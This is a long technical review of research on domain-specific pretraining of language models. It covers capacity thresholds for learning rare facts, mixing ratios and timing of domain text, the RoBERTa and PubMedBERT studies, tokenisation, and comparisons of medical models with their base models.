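1. Suppose each fact comes up with frequency p within the domain's text, and the domain has a share r of the corpus. The fact then comes up with frequency r · p overall. Storing one bit about it saves one bit of loss each time, so the total loss falls by r · p.
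2. The loss on web text falls with the capacity spent on it according to a power law, L(M) = C + A · M^(−α), where C is the part that no amount of capacity can remove. One more bit lowers this loss by α · A · M^(−α−1). Web text has a share of 1 − r, so the total loss falls by (1 − r) times that amount.
3. The facts are worth storing only if the first gain is larger than the second, which means r · p > (1 − r) · α · A · M^(−α−1).
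4. Setting the two sides equal gives the critical ratio:

r / (1 − r) = α · A / (p · M^(α+1))

When r is small, the left side is almost equal to r. The critical ratio is then proportional to 1/M^(α+1), a power law in model size.

Each bit of capacity used to store facts lowers the loss by the same amount, while each further bit used for web text lowers it by less. A small model should therefore use all its capacity for web text. Past a critical size, additional capacity lowers the loss more if it goes to facts, until the model has stored them all. The biographies are all equally frequent, so they become worth storing at the same model size, which makes the transition abrupt. If the corpus contained only facts, nothing would compete with them for capacity, and storage would grow in proportion to model size, as Allen-Zhu and Li found. The same reasoning explains why their random filler did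 so little harm after long training, since storing it would hardly have lowered the loss.

For example, a model with 500 million parameters holds a billion bits. Gu and colleagues fitted α = 0.283 to their web text. With that value, if the model's loss on web text is still 1 bit per token above the minimum, C, the next bit used for web text lowers the loss by 0.283 × 1 / 10⁹, or 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. If each fact comes up once in 10 million tokens of domain text, the critical share is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 10⁻⁷ = 0.0028, or 0.28%. The table extends this calculation to larger models.

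| Parameters | Capacity | Critical share for the domain | How often a fact must come up in the whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1 billion bits | 0.28% | Once in 3.5 billion tokens |
| 5 billion | 10 billion bits | 0.015% | Once in 68 billion tokens |
| 50 billion | 100 billion bits | 0.0008% | Once in 1.3 trillion tokens |

Each tenfold increase in size cuts the critical share by a factor of 10^1.283, or about 19. The inputs other than α are invented, so this factor is more informative than the shares.

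The calculation ignores how many times a model must see a fact to learn it. In a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, a fact that appears once every 1.3 trillion tokens would appear four or five times, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 100 exposures to store even 1 bit per parameter. In large models, then, too few exposures are likely to limit the learning of rare facts before capacity does. Calderon and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the strongest models in their tests had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts.

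To test the exponent, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared with different frequencies. The biographies made up 1% of the training mixture. For each model size, they identified the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80%. This frequency decreased with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.152, reasonably close to the predicted 1.283.

The two main experiments agree with the formula less well. If a 70-million-parameter model can learn 320,000 biographies at a share of about 0.3, a 410-million-parameter model should learn four times as many at about 0.15, or 0.18 with the measured exponent. But it learned almost nothing at 0.3, or at 0.2 even with four times the training. This failure isn't decisive, because the theory assumes complete training and the larger model saw each biography fewer times. Still, it suggests that results from one small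 model aren't a reliable basis for calculating an exact mixing ratio for a larger one.

The theory also assumes that the facts and the web text share no information, which is true of facts about invented people but not of most professional fields. A medical fact may be easier to store in a model that has already learned some biology from the web.

### Thresholds for real facts and for skills

Gu and colleagues next looked for the same power law in models that other developers had trained, using PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about Wikipedia subjects. Nobody could count the facts in these models' training data, so they used each subject's Wikipedia page views as a substitute. They defined a model's threshold as the lowest popularity above which it answered 60% of questions correctly. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the threshold generally fell as a power law in model size,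 but the slope differed between families.

This supports the claim that larger models can learn less popular facts, but not the claim that learning is abrupt, because the method finds a 60% point on any curve that rises through 60%, even a gradual one. Kandpal and colleagues found that the accuracy of BLOOM-176B rose only gradually with document counts, and Gu and colleagues themselves expect transitions to be less visible in mixed material, where facts differ in frequency and difficulty. Page views also measure how popular a subject is, not how often a particular fact about it appears.

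*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested factual recall in 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Recall rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.794), so each doubling in size added about the same amount to the score. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, by contrast, doubling the size doubled the number of stored facts. A frequency threshold that falls as models grow could produce the slower rise in recall. If the test questions are spread evenly over the logarithm of frequency, each doubling in size lets the model answer about the same number of new questions.

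Thresholds also apply to skills, so a skill that applies to many problems can still be too rare in the training data for a small model to learn. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues put worked examples of calculating the slope of a line into a collection of mathematical web pages, then mixed the collection with ordinary web text. Accuracy on new slope problems stayed low until the share of mathematical text or the size of the model passed a critical point. The model had seen fewer than 5% of the possible problems when it reached 60% accuracy, so it had learned a procedure and not just memorized answers.

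### Fewer facts or shorter ones

The formula for the critical ratio suggests two ways to help a model learn a domain without increasing the domain's share, both by raising the frequency of each fact, p. One is to drop some facts so that the rest appear more often. Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million-parameter model, keeping the biographies' share at 0.2. The accuracy figures below cover all 1.28 million people, including those dropped.

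| Biographies kept | Accuracy over all 1.28 million | Rise in loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% | 0.001 |
| 800,000 | 1.2% | 0.021 |
| 720,000 | 39.8% | 0.020 |
| 640,000 | 37.5% | 0.021 |
| 320,000 | 23.5% | 0.019 |

Discarding 44% of the biographies raised accuracy from chance to almost 40%. In one respect, the result also agrees with the formula, which puts the critical share for 1.28 million biographies between 0.29 and 0.31 if the limit at a share of 0.2 is between 720,000 and 800,000. This fits the earlier experiment, in which accuracy was still at chance at a share of 0.3 but the model had learned most of the biographies at 0.4.

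The losses on web text fit the explanation less well. When the model failed to learn the full set of biographies, its loss on web text hardly rose, although biographies made up a fifth of its training tokens. When it learned 720,000 of them, the loss rose by 0.020, as expected if they took capacity from web text. But the loss rose just as much with 800,000 biographies, even though the model could recall almost none of them. Perhaps it had started to store them, but not well enough to give exact answers.

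The other remedy is to state the facts in fewer words. To test this, Gu and colleagues collected Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people, with ten paraphrases of each, and continued training a partly trained 410-million-parameter model on a mixture containing 10% biographies. They then replaced some of the passes over this text with a compact line for each person that gave only the name, birth date and occupation. Adding compact lines equal to 10% of the original text roughly doubled the frequency of each fact and quadrupled the number of birth dates the model learned. At 30%, the frequency tripled and the number of birth dates learned rose 20-fold.

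Both methods have drawbacks for specialists. Dropping facts at random does not help a hospital that needs the facts the developer dropped. Compact lines help only with the details someone chose to include, and the test here was on birth dates, which every line contained. A list of drug interactions would suit this format, but the reasoning in a court opinion would be much harder to compress.

In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) provide further evidence for training on fewer facts. They selected training data using only the model's training loss, aiming to limit the number of facts and make their frequencies more even. On a Wikipedia corpus, a model with 110 million parameters memorised 1.3 times as many facts about entities as it did with ordinary training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full dataset. They also found that when the facts contain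 more information than the model can hold, accuracy falls below what its capacity would allow, especially if some facts are much more common than others. A small model seems to use part of its capacity on facts it never learns well enough to recall.

### Repeating domain text throughout pretraining

In March 2026, researchers at a company that sells data curation reported that a small share of domain text is useful, although the experiments with biographies seem to imply the opposite. The researchers mixed small amounts of specialist text into pretraining from the start, a method they call specialised pretraining, and then fine-tuned the models on the same text. The usual approach is to keep the specialist text for fine-tuning.

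The experiments used three collections of about 300 million tokens each: chemistry, mathematical proofs, and music, much of it written in a text notation. Models with 1 billion parameters were pretrained on 200 billion tokens. Domain text made up 0.1% of those tokens (less than one pass through a collection), 1% (about seven passes), 2% (about 13) or 5% (about 33). The comparison model was pretrained only on general text. During fine-tuning, every model could be trained on the domain text repeatedly for as long as its loss on held-out domain text kept falling, so the comparison model was not limited to a fixed number of passes.

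The first results column below shows how much lower the final loss on held-out text was with specialised pretraining. The second shows how many times fewer pretraining tokens the method needed to match the comparison model's best result. The third shows how far the specialised 1-billion-parameter model closed the gap between the ordinary 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models.

| Domain | Reduction in loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Gap to the 3-billion-parameter model closed |
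|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

The method reduced loss only slightly, but it needed much less training. In music, it matched the comparison model's 200-billion-token result with about 114 billion tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests rose by up to 6 percentage points in mathematics and 4 in music theory, and the specialised models also forgot less general text during fine-tuning.

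The company has a commercial interest in showing that developers should select their pretraining data more carefully. That is no reason to dismiss the measurements, but the most striking result, a small model beating one three times its size, holds for only one of the three domains. In chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text, the larger model kept most of its advantage. The researchers also argue that the smaller model is cheaper overall, but they estimate that the savings begin only after about a trillion tokens of use, far more than many organisations would need.

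Repeating domain text helps only up to a point. At a share of 10%, the loss on held-out music text was lowest early in training but later rose as the model overfitted, learning the details of the training text at the expense of other text in the domain. Smaller shares did better in longer runs, though 2% overtook 5% only after more than 200 billion tokens. With a collection of 3 million tokens, even a 0.1% share meant repeating the collection about 67 times over 200 billion tokens of training, and specialised pretraining could do worse than the ordinary method.

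### When to introduce domain text

The same researchers tested whether the timing mattered by mixing general text back into fine-tuning, a common way to reduce forgetting. With 10% or 20% general text, models that had not seen the music collection in pretraining still did worse than those that had. For a collection of 30 million tokens, however, adding the domain text only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than repeating it from the start, because it avoided most of the overfitting.

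Liu and colleagues found similar effects with much larger supplies of specialist text. They trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, starting with general web text and adding specialist text partway through. After fine-tuning on Python code, the 1-billion-parameter model had a loss of 1.888 if 20% of its later pretraining text had been code, and 2.174 if all its pretraining text had come from the web. Adding mathematics made no difference to the loss on Python, so the benefit came from specialist text that matched the fine-tuning task, not from variety in general.

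One experiment compared adding a moderate share of code early in training with switching entirely to code later. In the first condition, code made up 20% of the text from 12.6 billion tokens onwards, or about 23 billion tokens of code in total. In the second, it made up all of the text from 83 billion tokens onwards, or about 45 billion in total. Despite containing less code, the first condition gave a lower loss on code after fine-tuning and preserved more of the model's performance on web text. The conditions differed in both timing and concentration, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

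A separate experiment varied both the share of code and the point in training when it was introduced. High shares worked well if they started early, but late additions worked better at lower shares. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers can't make up for a late start by using more domain text. They suggest that a model's internal representations become harder to change as training goes on. That could limit what a company gains by adapting a finished model, the usual choice when it can't afford to pretrain its own.

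### Why small shares fail in one case and help in the other

The 70-million-parameter model learned nothing about biographies that made up 20% of its training text, while the 1-billion-parameter models benefited from domain text at shares of 1% to 5%. Repetition can't explain the difference, because the biographies appeared about 3,000 times and the domain collections at most 33. The biographies also came up far more frequently. At a share of 20%, each biography appeared about once in 160 million tokens, while at a share of 2%, each domain document appeared once in 15 billion tokens, or about 94 times less often.

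The difference in what the two groups measured explains much more. Gu and colleagues tested models on arbitrary facts about invented people, which a model could only get right by memorising them, since nothing about one person helps to predict another's birthday. The company's researchers measured the average loss on domain text that the model had never seen. To lower that loss, a model has to learn what the documents have in common, such as the notation for a melody or the usual steps in a proof. If domain text is 2% of the corpus, a pattern that makes up one in a thousand domain tokens appears once in every 50,000 tokens overall, which is thousands of times more often than any of the biographies.

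The capacity formula covers both cases. A bit used to store a common pattern helps whenever the pattern appears in any document, so the pattern can be worth storing even when the domain's share is small, while a bit used to store one person's birthday helps only when that person comes up. Banaei and colleagues' experiment with inserted scientific papers showed a similar division.

Model size also contributes. By Gu and colleagues' power law, a model with 1 billion parameters should be able to store facts 21 to 30 times rarer than a model with 70 million can. Given the smaller model's threshold of about 0.3, the larger model's threshold would be roughly one appearance in every 2 to 4 billion tokens. A fact stated in only one document of the domain collections appears once in 15 billion tokens, which would still be several times too rare. If this extrapolation is roughly right, the models learned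 the general character of a field from specialised pretraining at a 2% share, but few of the facts that appeared only once in the collection.

The comparison is less direct because the company's models were all fine-tuned on domain text alone before the final measurement, while the models trained on biographies were not. A small share of domain text in pretraining therefore only had to prepare the company's models to learn from fine-tuning. The clearest way to check this explanation would be to test recall of arbitrary facts and loss on unseen domain text in the same model, which neither group did.

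A developer could therefore make medical text 1% of the training mixture, see the loss on medical text fall, and still have a model that can't recall the dose of a rarely prescribed drug. To detect this, the developer would have to test recall of rare facts separately, at the model size it plans to use. Gu and colleagues warn that a small trial model may be below the size threshold for learning a dataset that a larger model would learn easily, so a failed trial doesn't show that the data is useless.

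## The first controlled tests of domain-specific pretraining

By 2020, several groups had reported that further training on specialist text improved a general-purpose model, but each had studied a single domain. Two studies from that year tested the idea more carefully. Gururangan and colleagues continued pretraining one general-purpose model on each of four domains separately. In *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (published in 2021), Gu, Tinn and colleagues asked whether a biomedical model needs general text at all.

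The models in both studies had only about 100 million parameters and could not follow instructions in a prompt. For each task, the researchers added a small output layer and fine-tuned the whole model on labelled examples. The scores therefore measure how well pretraining prepared a model to learn a task, such as sorting sentences or finding drug names, and are weak evidence of whether it could recall a rare fact.

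### Continuing RoBERTa's training on one domain

Gururangan and colleagues started from RoBERTa, a model trained on 160 gigabytes of books, encyclopedia articles, news, stories and web pages. They trained four copies for another 12,500 steps each, one on biomedical papers, one on computer science papers, one on news and one on Amazon reviews. This was about one pass through each collection, or between 2 and 8 billion tokens. They then measured every model's loss in predicting masked words in held-out text from every domain.

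| Model | Text like RoBERTa's own corpus | Biomedical papers | Computer science papers | News | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.63 | 1.08 | 2.10 |
| Adapted to biomedical papers | 1.63 | 0.99 | 1.63 | 1.69 | 2.59 |
| Adapted to computer science papers | 1.82 | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.92 | 2.78 |
| Adapted to news | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| Adapted to reviews | 2.07 | 2.23 | 2.44 | 2.27 | 1.93 |

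The loss on biomedical papers fell from 1.32 to 0.99, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct hidden token rose from about 27% to 37%. The loss also fell on computer science papers and reviews, but it rose slightly on news, from 1.08 to 1.16. RoBERTa had already trained on plenty of news, which explains why it had little to gain, but not why it got worse.

All four adapted models also got worse on text like RoBERTa's original corpus, an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities during narrower training. The damage was smallest for news, the domain closest to the original corpus, and largest for reviews, which are much shorter than the other documents. No model improved outside its own domain, even on neighbouring domains. The computer science model's loss on biomedical papers rose from 1.32 to 1.43, while the biomedical model's loss on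 computer science papers stayed the same.

### Task scores and the irrelevant-domain control

Further pretraining gives a model more text as well as a different kind of text, so a better score afterwards could come from the extra training alone. For each task, Gururangan and colleagues therefore also tested a model adapted for the same number of steps to a domain unlike the task's own. They used the reviews model for biomedical tasks, the news model for computer science, the computer science model for news and the biomedical model for reviews.

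The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Each score is an average over five fine-tuning runs.

| Task | Labelled training examples | RoBERTa | Adapted to the task's domain | Adapted to an irrelevant domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical: chemical–protein relations (ChemProt) | 4,169 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
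| Biomedical: roles of sentences in abstracts (RCT) | 18,040 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| Computer science: purposes of citations (ACL-ARC) | 1,688 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Computer science: relations between concepts (SciERC) | 3,219 | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| News: partisanship (HyperPartisan) | 515 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
| News: topics (AGNews) | 115,000 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Reviews: helpfulness | 115,251 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
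| Reviews: film sentiment (IMDB) | 20,000 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

Training on the relevant domain gave better results than training on an irrelevant one on all eight tasks, so extra training alone can't explain the gains. Training on the irrelevant domain made the model worse than RoBERTa on five tasks but helped on both computer science tasks, which suggests that part of the gain there came from extra training of any kind.

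The gap between the last two columns overstates the benefit of relevant text, though, because training on a distant domain itself hurt performance. The improvement over RoBERTa is a fairer measure. Training on a closer domain did less harm. The news model scored 65.5 on review helpfulness and 95.0 on film sentiment, about the same as RoBERTa. Continuing RoBERTa's training on its original mixture would have been a useful further control.

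The largest gain, 12.4 points on ACL-ARC, is one of the least certain. The test set has 139 items in six classes, and the score weights every class equally, so a few answers in a small class can change it a lot. On the development set, the same adaptation raised the score only from 71.3 to 73.2. HyperPartisan has only 65 test articles, and its development score fell from 84.0 to 79.1. The SciERC result is more convincing because the score rose by 3.5 points on the test set and 4.6 on the development set.

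### How well vocabulary overlap predicted the gains

Before training, Gururangan and colleagues also compared each domain's most frequent words with those in text like RoBERTa's corpus. News and reviews overlapped strongly with that text, while the two kinds of scientific paper overlapped much less. The researchers expected the less similar domains to benefit more from domain-specific pretraining.

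Adaptation raised scores by an average of 8.0 points in computer science, 1.4 in biomedicine, 0.9 for reviews and 0.8 for news, which follows the order of similarity. But ACL-ARC accounts for most of the computer science gain, and both computer science tasks have few labelled examples. The gains don't follow that order among the four tasks with more than 5,000 examples, where they were 0.4 points for the biomedical task, 0.4 and 1.4 for the review tasks and zero for AGNews. Overlap was therefore a reasonable rough guide to the gains, but results from four domains with two tasks each can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of scarce labels.

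A whole domain can also be broader than a task needs. A model further pretrained only on a task's own unlabelled text beat the domain-adapted model on five of the eight tasks. In a version of RCT with 500 labelled examples, this kind of training was nearly 60 times faster than domain adaptation. But it didn't transfer well, even between tasks that both use biomedical abstracts. A model adapted to the RCT text scored 80.4 on ChemProt, compared with 82.6 for one adapted to ChemProt's own text. Domain adaptation followed by task adaptation gave the best or nearly the best result on every task.

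### A vocabulary built from biomedical text

Continued pretraining normally keeps the original model's vocabulary. Gu, Tinn and colleagues considered this a serious disadvantage. The merging procedure stops at a preset size, about 30,000 entries for BERT, so only words common in the text used to build the vocabulary get entries of their own. (BERT's method, WordPiece, chooses merges by how much they improve a simple model of the text, not by raw frequency, but the effect is similar.)

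BERT's vocabulary came from Wikipedia and books. It includes "diabetes" and "insulin" as whole words, but it splits "naloxone", a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, into "na", "lo", "xon" and "e". It splits "acetyltransferase", a type of enzyme, into seven pieces. Few of these pieces mean anything in medicine, and Gu, Tinn and colleagues argue that a model then has to use capacity and training to put the terms back together.

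The vocabulary of their own model, PubMedBERT, was built from PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, and contains both words as single entries. The researchers trained the model from scratch on 14 million abstracts, about 3 billion words. They compared it with BioBERT, which started as BERT, kept BERT's vocabulary and then trained on PubMed.

### The benchmark scores

To compare the models, the researchers assembled BLURB, a benchmark of 13 biomedical datasets covering six types of task. The overall score averages the scores within each type and then averages those six results. PubMedBERT scored 81.16, BioBERT 80.34, RoBERTa 76.46 and BERT 76.11. RoBERTa had trained on ten times as much general text as BERT but scored only 0.35 points higher.

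The researchers concluded that biomedical models gain nothing from general text. PubMedBERT's lead over BioBERT can't establish this, because the two models differ in both vocabulary and starting point. The researchers trained another model with the PubMed vocabulary, first on general text and then on PubMed, using the same total compute as PubMedBERT. It scored 80.03, 1.13 points below PubMedBERT.

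Each of the six task types has equal weight in the score, regardless of the size of its test set, so its contribution to the overall gap is the difference on that type divided by six. The averages and contributions below are calculated from the published scores, and rounding slightly affects the sums.

| Task type | Test items | PubMedBERT | BioBERT | Contribution to PubMedBERT's lead | General text first, PubMed vocabulary | Contribution to PubMedBERT's lead |
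|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names of entities (5 datasets) | 25,756 | 86.08 | 85.81 | 0.04 | 85.90 | 0.03 |
| Finding elements of clinical trials | 16,364 | 73.38 | 73.18 | 0.03 | 73.80 | −0.07 |
| Relations between entities (3 datasets) | 21,995 | 81.19 | 79.79 | 0.23 | 80.49 | 0.12 |
| Sentence similarity | 20 | 92.30 | 89.52 | 0.46 | 89.93 | 0.40 |
| Document classification | 371 | 82.32 | 81.54 | 0.13 | 83.14 | −0.14 |
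| Question answering (2 datasets) | 640 | 71.70 | 72.19 | −0.08 | 66.92 | 0.80 |
| Overall | | 81.16 | 80.34 | 0.82 | 80.03 | 1.13 |

The sentence similarity task, which has only 20 test pairs, accounts for 0.46 points (56%) of PubMedBERT's 0.82-point lead over BioBERT. The task's score is the correlation between the model's ratings and those of experts, multiplied by 100. With 20 pairs, a standard 95% confidence interval around PubMedBERT's score of 92.3 runs from about 81 to 97, so the 2.8-point gap between the models on this task could easily be due to chance. The researchers averaged ten fine-tuning runs, which reduces the randomness from training but not from the choice of the 20 test pairs.

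When both models use the same vocabulary, sentence similarity and question answering together contribute 1.19 points, more than the whole gap of 1.13. BioASQ, a set of 140 yes-or-no questions, contributes 0.71 of those points. PubMedBERT scored 87.56 on it and the model that began with general text scored 79.00, a difference of about 12 questions.

BioASQ scores also changed a great deal when the researchers altered PubMedBERT in other ways. Adding full-text articles to the abstracts lowered the score to 83.43, and training on them for longer raised it to 87.20. *Fine-Tuning Large Neural Language Models for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that fine-tuning is hard to do reliably with small labelled datasets, and BioASQ has only 670 training questions. Gu, Tinn and colleagues point to high variance to explain why BioBERT beat PubMedBERT on the other question-answering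 set. The same caution should apply to the small datasets on which PubMedBERT did better.

### The results without the smallest tests

The next table leaves out sentence similarity and question answering and averages the other four task types.

| Model | Vocabulary | Pretraining text | BLURB score | Average of the other four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | General | General | 76.46 | 78.37 |
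| BioBERT | General | General, then PubMed | 80.34 | 80.08 |
| Comparison model | PubMed | General, then PubMed | 80.03 | 80.83 |
| PubMedBERT, half the compute | PubMed | PubMed | 80.23 | 80.47 |
| PubMedBERT | PubMed | PubMed | 81.16 | 80.74 |

Biomedical text still clearly helps. PubMedBERT leads RoBERTa by 2.4 points and BioBERT leads RoBERTa by 1.7, so continued pretraining provided about 70% of the improvement. PubMedBERT also still leads BioBERT by 0.66 points, and it scored higher on 11 of the 13 datasets. This supports PubMedBERT's changes as a whole but doesn't show which of them helped.

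With the same vocabulary and compute, the model that began with general text scores 0.09 points higher than PubMedBERT, which is effectively a tie, so the evidence against general text does not hold up. Also leaving out document classification, another fairly small test, would put PubMedBERT ahead by 0.15 points.

The half-compute model allows a more direct test, because it had the PubMed stage without the general stage before it. On the full benchmark, adding the general stage lowered the score by 0.20 points. On the four remaining types, it raised the average by 0.36, slightly more than the 0.27 gained by using the same compute to train on more PubMed text. These differences are too small to show that general text is better. They suggest that the study supports the narrower conclusion that, when biomedical text is plentiful, starting with general text has no clear advantage over training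 longer on biomedical text.

### An independent comparison

El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Re-train or Train from Scratch?*, ran a similar comparison with larger test sets, from 1,422 to 45,404 examples. They trained all their own models with the same settings, on general text or on a medical corpus that was half PubMed abstracts and half clinical notes. They trained some models in one stage and others in two. Models that began with medical text also had a medical vocabulary. Each score is an average over ten fine-tuning runs.

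| Pretraining | Clinical concepts | Clinical inference | Chemical–protein relations | Drug interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 85.66 | 77.31 | 67.47 | 75.81 |
| Medical | 88.80 | 83.54 | 71.30 | 79.40 |
| General, then medical | 89.00 | 84.91 | 72.29 | 78.82 |
| Medical, then medical again | 89.20 | 84.32 | 72.97 | 80.11 |

Adding a medical stage to the general model raised its scores by 3.0 to 7.6 points. When both models had two stages, the purely medical model's scores relative to the one that began with general text were +0.20, −0.59, +0.68 and +1.29 points, an average lead of 0.4. Medical text therefore mattered far more than the starting point. The general stage was still useful, since the model trained on general and then medical text did better on three of the four tasks than the model with a single medical stage.

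El Boukkouri and colleagues conclude that continuing to train an existing general model is preferable after accounting for cost. They also warn that a purely medical model can look worse simply because it has trained for less time, and that all their models may have been undertrained.

### Does splitting words do harm?

One certain advantage of the PubMed vocabulary is that it shortens inputs. A BioASQ question with its reference text takes 702 pieces on average with BERT's vocabulary and 541 with PubMed's. The models could read only 512 pieces, so about 73% of an average-length input fits with BERT's vocabulary and 95% with PubMed's. A specialist vocabulary could therefore improve question answering just by letting the model see more of the passage.

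It is less clear that splitting terms into fragments makes them harder to learn. Carrino, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2021), in *Biomedical and Clinical Language Models for Spanish*, found that models identified medical terms less accurately when the tokeniser split them into more pieces, especially seven or more. But these terms also tend to be long and rare, and either property could explain the lower accuracy.

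The ablations in the PubMedBERT study give mixed evidence. Some models were trained with whole-word masking, which hides every piece of a chosen word, and others by hiding individual pieces. If only "xon" is hidden in "naloxone", it is easy to predict from the other pieces. PubMedBERT's average on the four larger task types was 0.29 points higher than that of a model that kept BERT's vocabulary and began with general text when both used whole-word masking, but 0.51 points lower when individual pieces were hidden. Switching PubMedBERT to whole-word masking raised its average by 1.09 points, so the masking method mattered more than the vocabulary.

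Jiménez Gutiérrez, Sun and Su (2023), in *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization*, tested the quality of the splits directly. Even PubMedBERT's tokeniser divides less common terms in odd places, as in "neuromod-ulation". They built a tokeniser that follows the meaningful parts of medical words much more closely. It scored 48.5 on a test of word division, compared with 19.2 for PubMedBERT's. They then trained two models on the same text, one with each tokeniser.

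The two models performed almost identically. On five datasets for finding entity names, the differences ranged from −0.4 to +0.7 points. With only 500 labelled examples, the model with the better tokeniser scored 0.3 to 2.0 points higher, but with 1,000 it did slightly worse on one dataset. It had no clear advantage in predicting rare words, and the models differed noticeably only on the most frequent words in the training text.

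An analysis of PubMedBERT's internal representations suggests why. The tokeniser splits "epicarditis", an inflammation of the heart's outer layer, into "epic", "ardi" and "tis". In the model's input, the word's nearest neighbours were mostly words containing the same fragments. After the model had processed the fragments together, the neighbours included names of inflammations in nearby heart tissue that are split quite differently. The study makes it unlikely that awkward splits alone explain much of a general-purpose model's trouble with rare terms, but it doesn't rule out harm from a general vocabulary, because both vocabularies it compares were built with medical terms in mind.

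### Where the 2020 findings apply

Gu, Tinn and colleagues limit their argument to domains with abundant text, such as biomedicine, where PubMed has more than 30 million abstracts and gains over a million a year. Microsoft's *Domain-specific language model pretraining for biomedical natural language processing*, a summary of the project for general readers, adds that general-purpose models remain necessary for uses such as web search, where nobody can predict a query's domain.

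Most specialties have much less text. Carrino and colleagues had 91 million tokens of Spanish clinical notes, too few to train a model from scratch, so they mixed them with about 970 million tokens of other biomedical text. The mixed models scored best on all three tasks, but by only 0.2 to 0.5 points over the best model trained without clinical notes. He, Frei and Schmitt (2026) found in *The Word and the Way* that the best choice among continued pretraining, training from scratch and a new vocabulary for German medical text depended on the task.

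Developers of larger models usually also want to keep general abilities that PubMedBERT never had. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), a paper on a large medical model, reports that in preliminary experiments, continuing to train a finished general model rarely improved its medical ability without weakening its general ability.

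## Whether further domain pretraining still helps large models

Current general-purpose models are far larger than those in the 2020 studies, train on trillions of tokens and answer questions from a prompt alone, so they may gain less from further pretraining on one domain. Developers still adapt them, especially for medicine, where they usually follow a stronger open model with a medical version. Testing whether the extra training helped requires comparing the adapted model with its base model, the general-purpose model it was built from.

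### Ten medical models and their base models

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for seven medical language models on exam-style questions. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended it to ten models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and added eight datasets built from clinical notes. The models in each pair have the same design and size and differ only in medical training. Most of the adaptation text came from PubMed articles, though some developers added exam questions, clinical guidelines or chatbot conversations.

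Changing only the punctuation of a prompt can affect a model's accuracy, so the researchers chose the prompt for each model separately. They combined 11 prompt formats with 10 sets of three example questions, tried all 110 combinations on validation data and kept the most accurate. Where a medical model came with a recommended format, they varied only the examples. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a win or a loss only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy excluded zero.

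The table shows the results from the medical models' side. The numbers of comparisons follow from the published percentages and exclusions.

| Test | Setting | Comparisons | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | Prompt without examples | 89 | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Prompt with three examples | 89 | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge | After fine-tuning | 26 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
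| Clinical notes | Prompt without examples | 75 | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Prompt with three examples | 30 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Clinical notes | After fine-tuning | 75 | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

The worst result, 56.7% losses on clinical notes, comes from only three datasets, two of which test acronyms. It excludes the other five, whose notes were too long to leave room for examples in the prompt. The result is therefore weak evidence about clinical notes in general.

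Many of the losses also reflect how the models answered rather than what they knew. An answer counted as correct only if the generated text matched exactly one option. When Jeong and colleagues restricted the output to the option letters, losses on medical knowledge with three examples in the prompt fell from 38.2% to 14.6%, while wins stayed about the same at 11.2%. BioMedGPT-LM-7B had lost all eight of its comparisons on clinical notes without examples in the prompt, often because it refused to answer or produced irrelevant text. With restricted output, it won four of the eight and lost three.

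Some of the wins have a similar explanation. Clinical-Camel-70B won seven of its eight comparisons on clinical notes when the prompt contained no examples. Its base model, Llama 2 70B, had not been trained to follow instructions, whereas Clinical-Camel's adaptation text included conversations. When the prompt included three examples to show the base model what to do, Clinical-Camel won none of its three comparisons. On medical knowledge, only BioMistral-7B beat its base model more often than it lost both with and without examples, and both models had low accuracy.

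The medical models did best when each pair was fine-tuned on a dataset's own training questions. They won 14 of 26 comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none, but the average gain in accuracy was just 1.6 percentage points. Gains tended to be less common for models built on Llama 3 than on the older Llama 2. Nearly all comparisons on clinical notes were ties. The researchers fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters in most models, and they acknowledge that updating every parameter might change the results.

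### Acronyms in clinical notes

The two acronym datasets, CASI and MIMIC-III, are the closest test here of domain-specific word senses. In a hospital note, for example, "RA" can mean rheumatoid arthritis, right atrium or room air. The datasets have about 3,300 and 3,500 test items, respectively, and for each item the model chooses the right expansion from a list. Because a few acronyms account for many of the items, Jeong and colleagues also calculated an average that gives every acronym equal weight.

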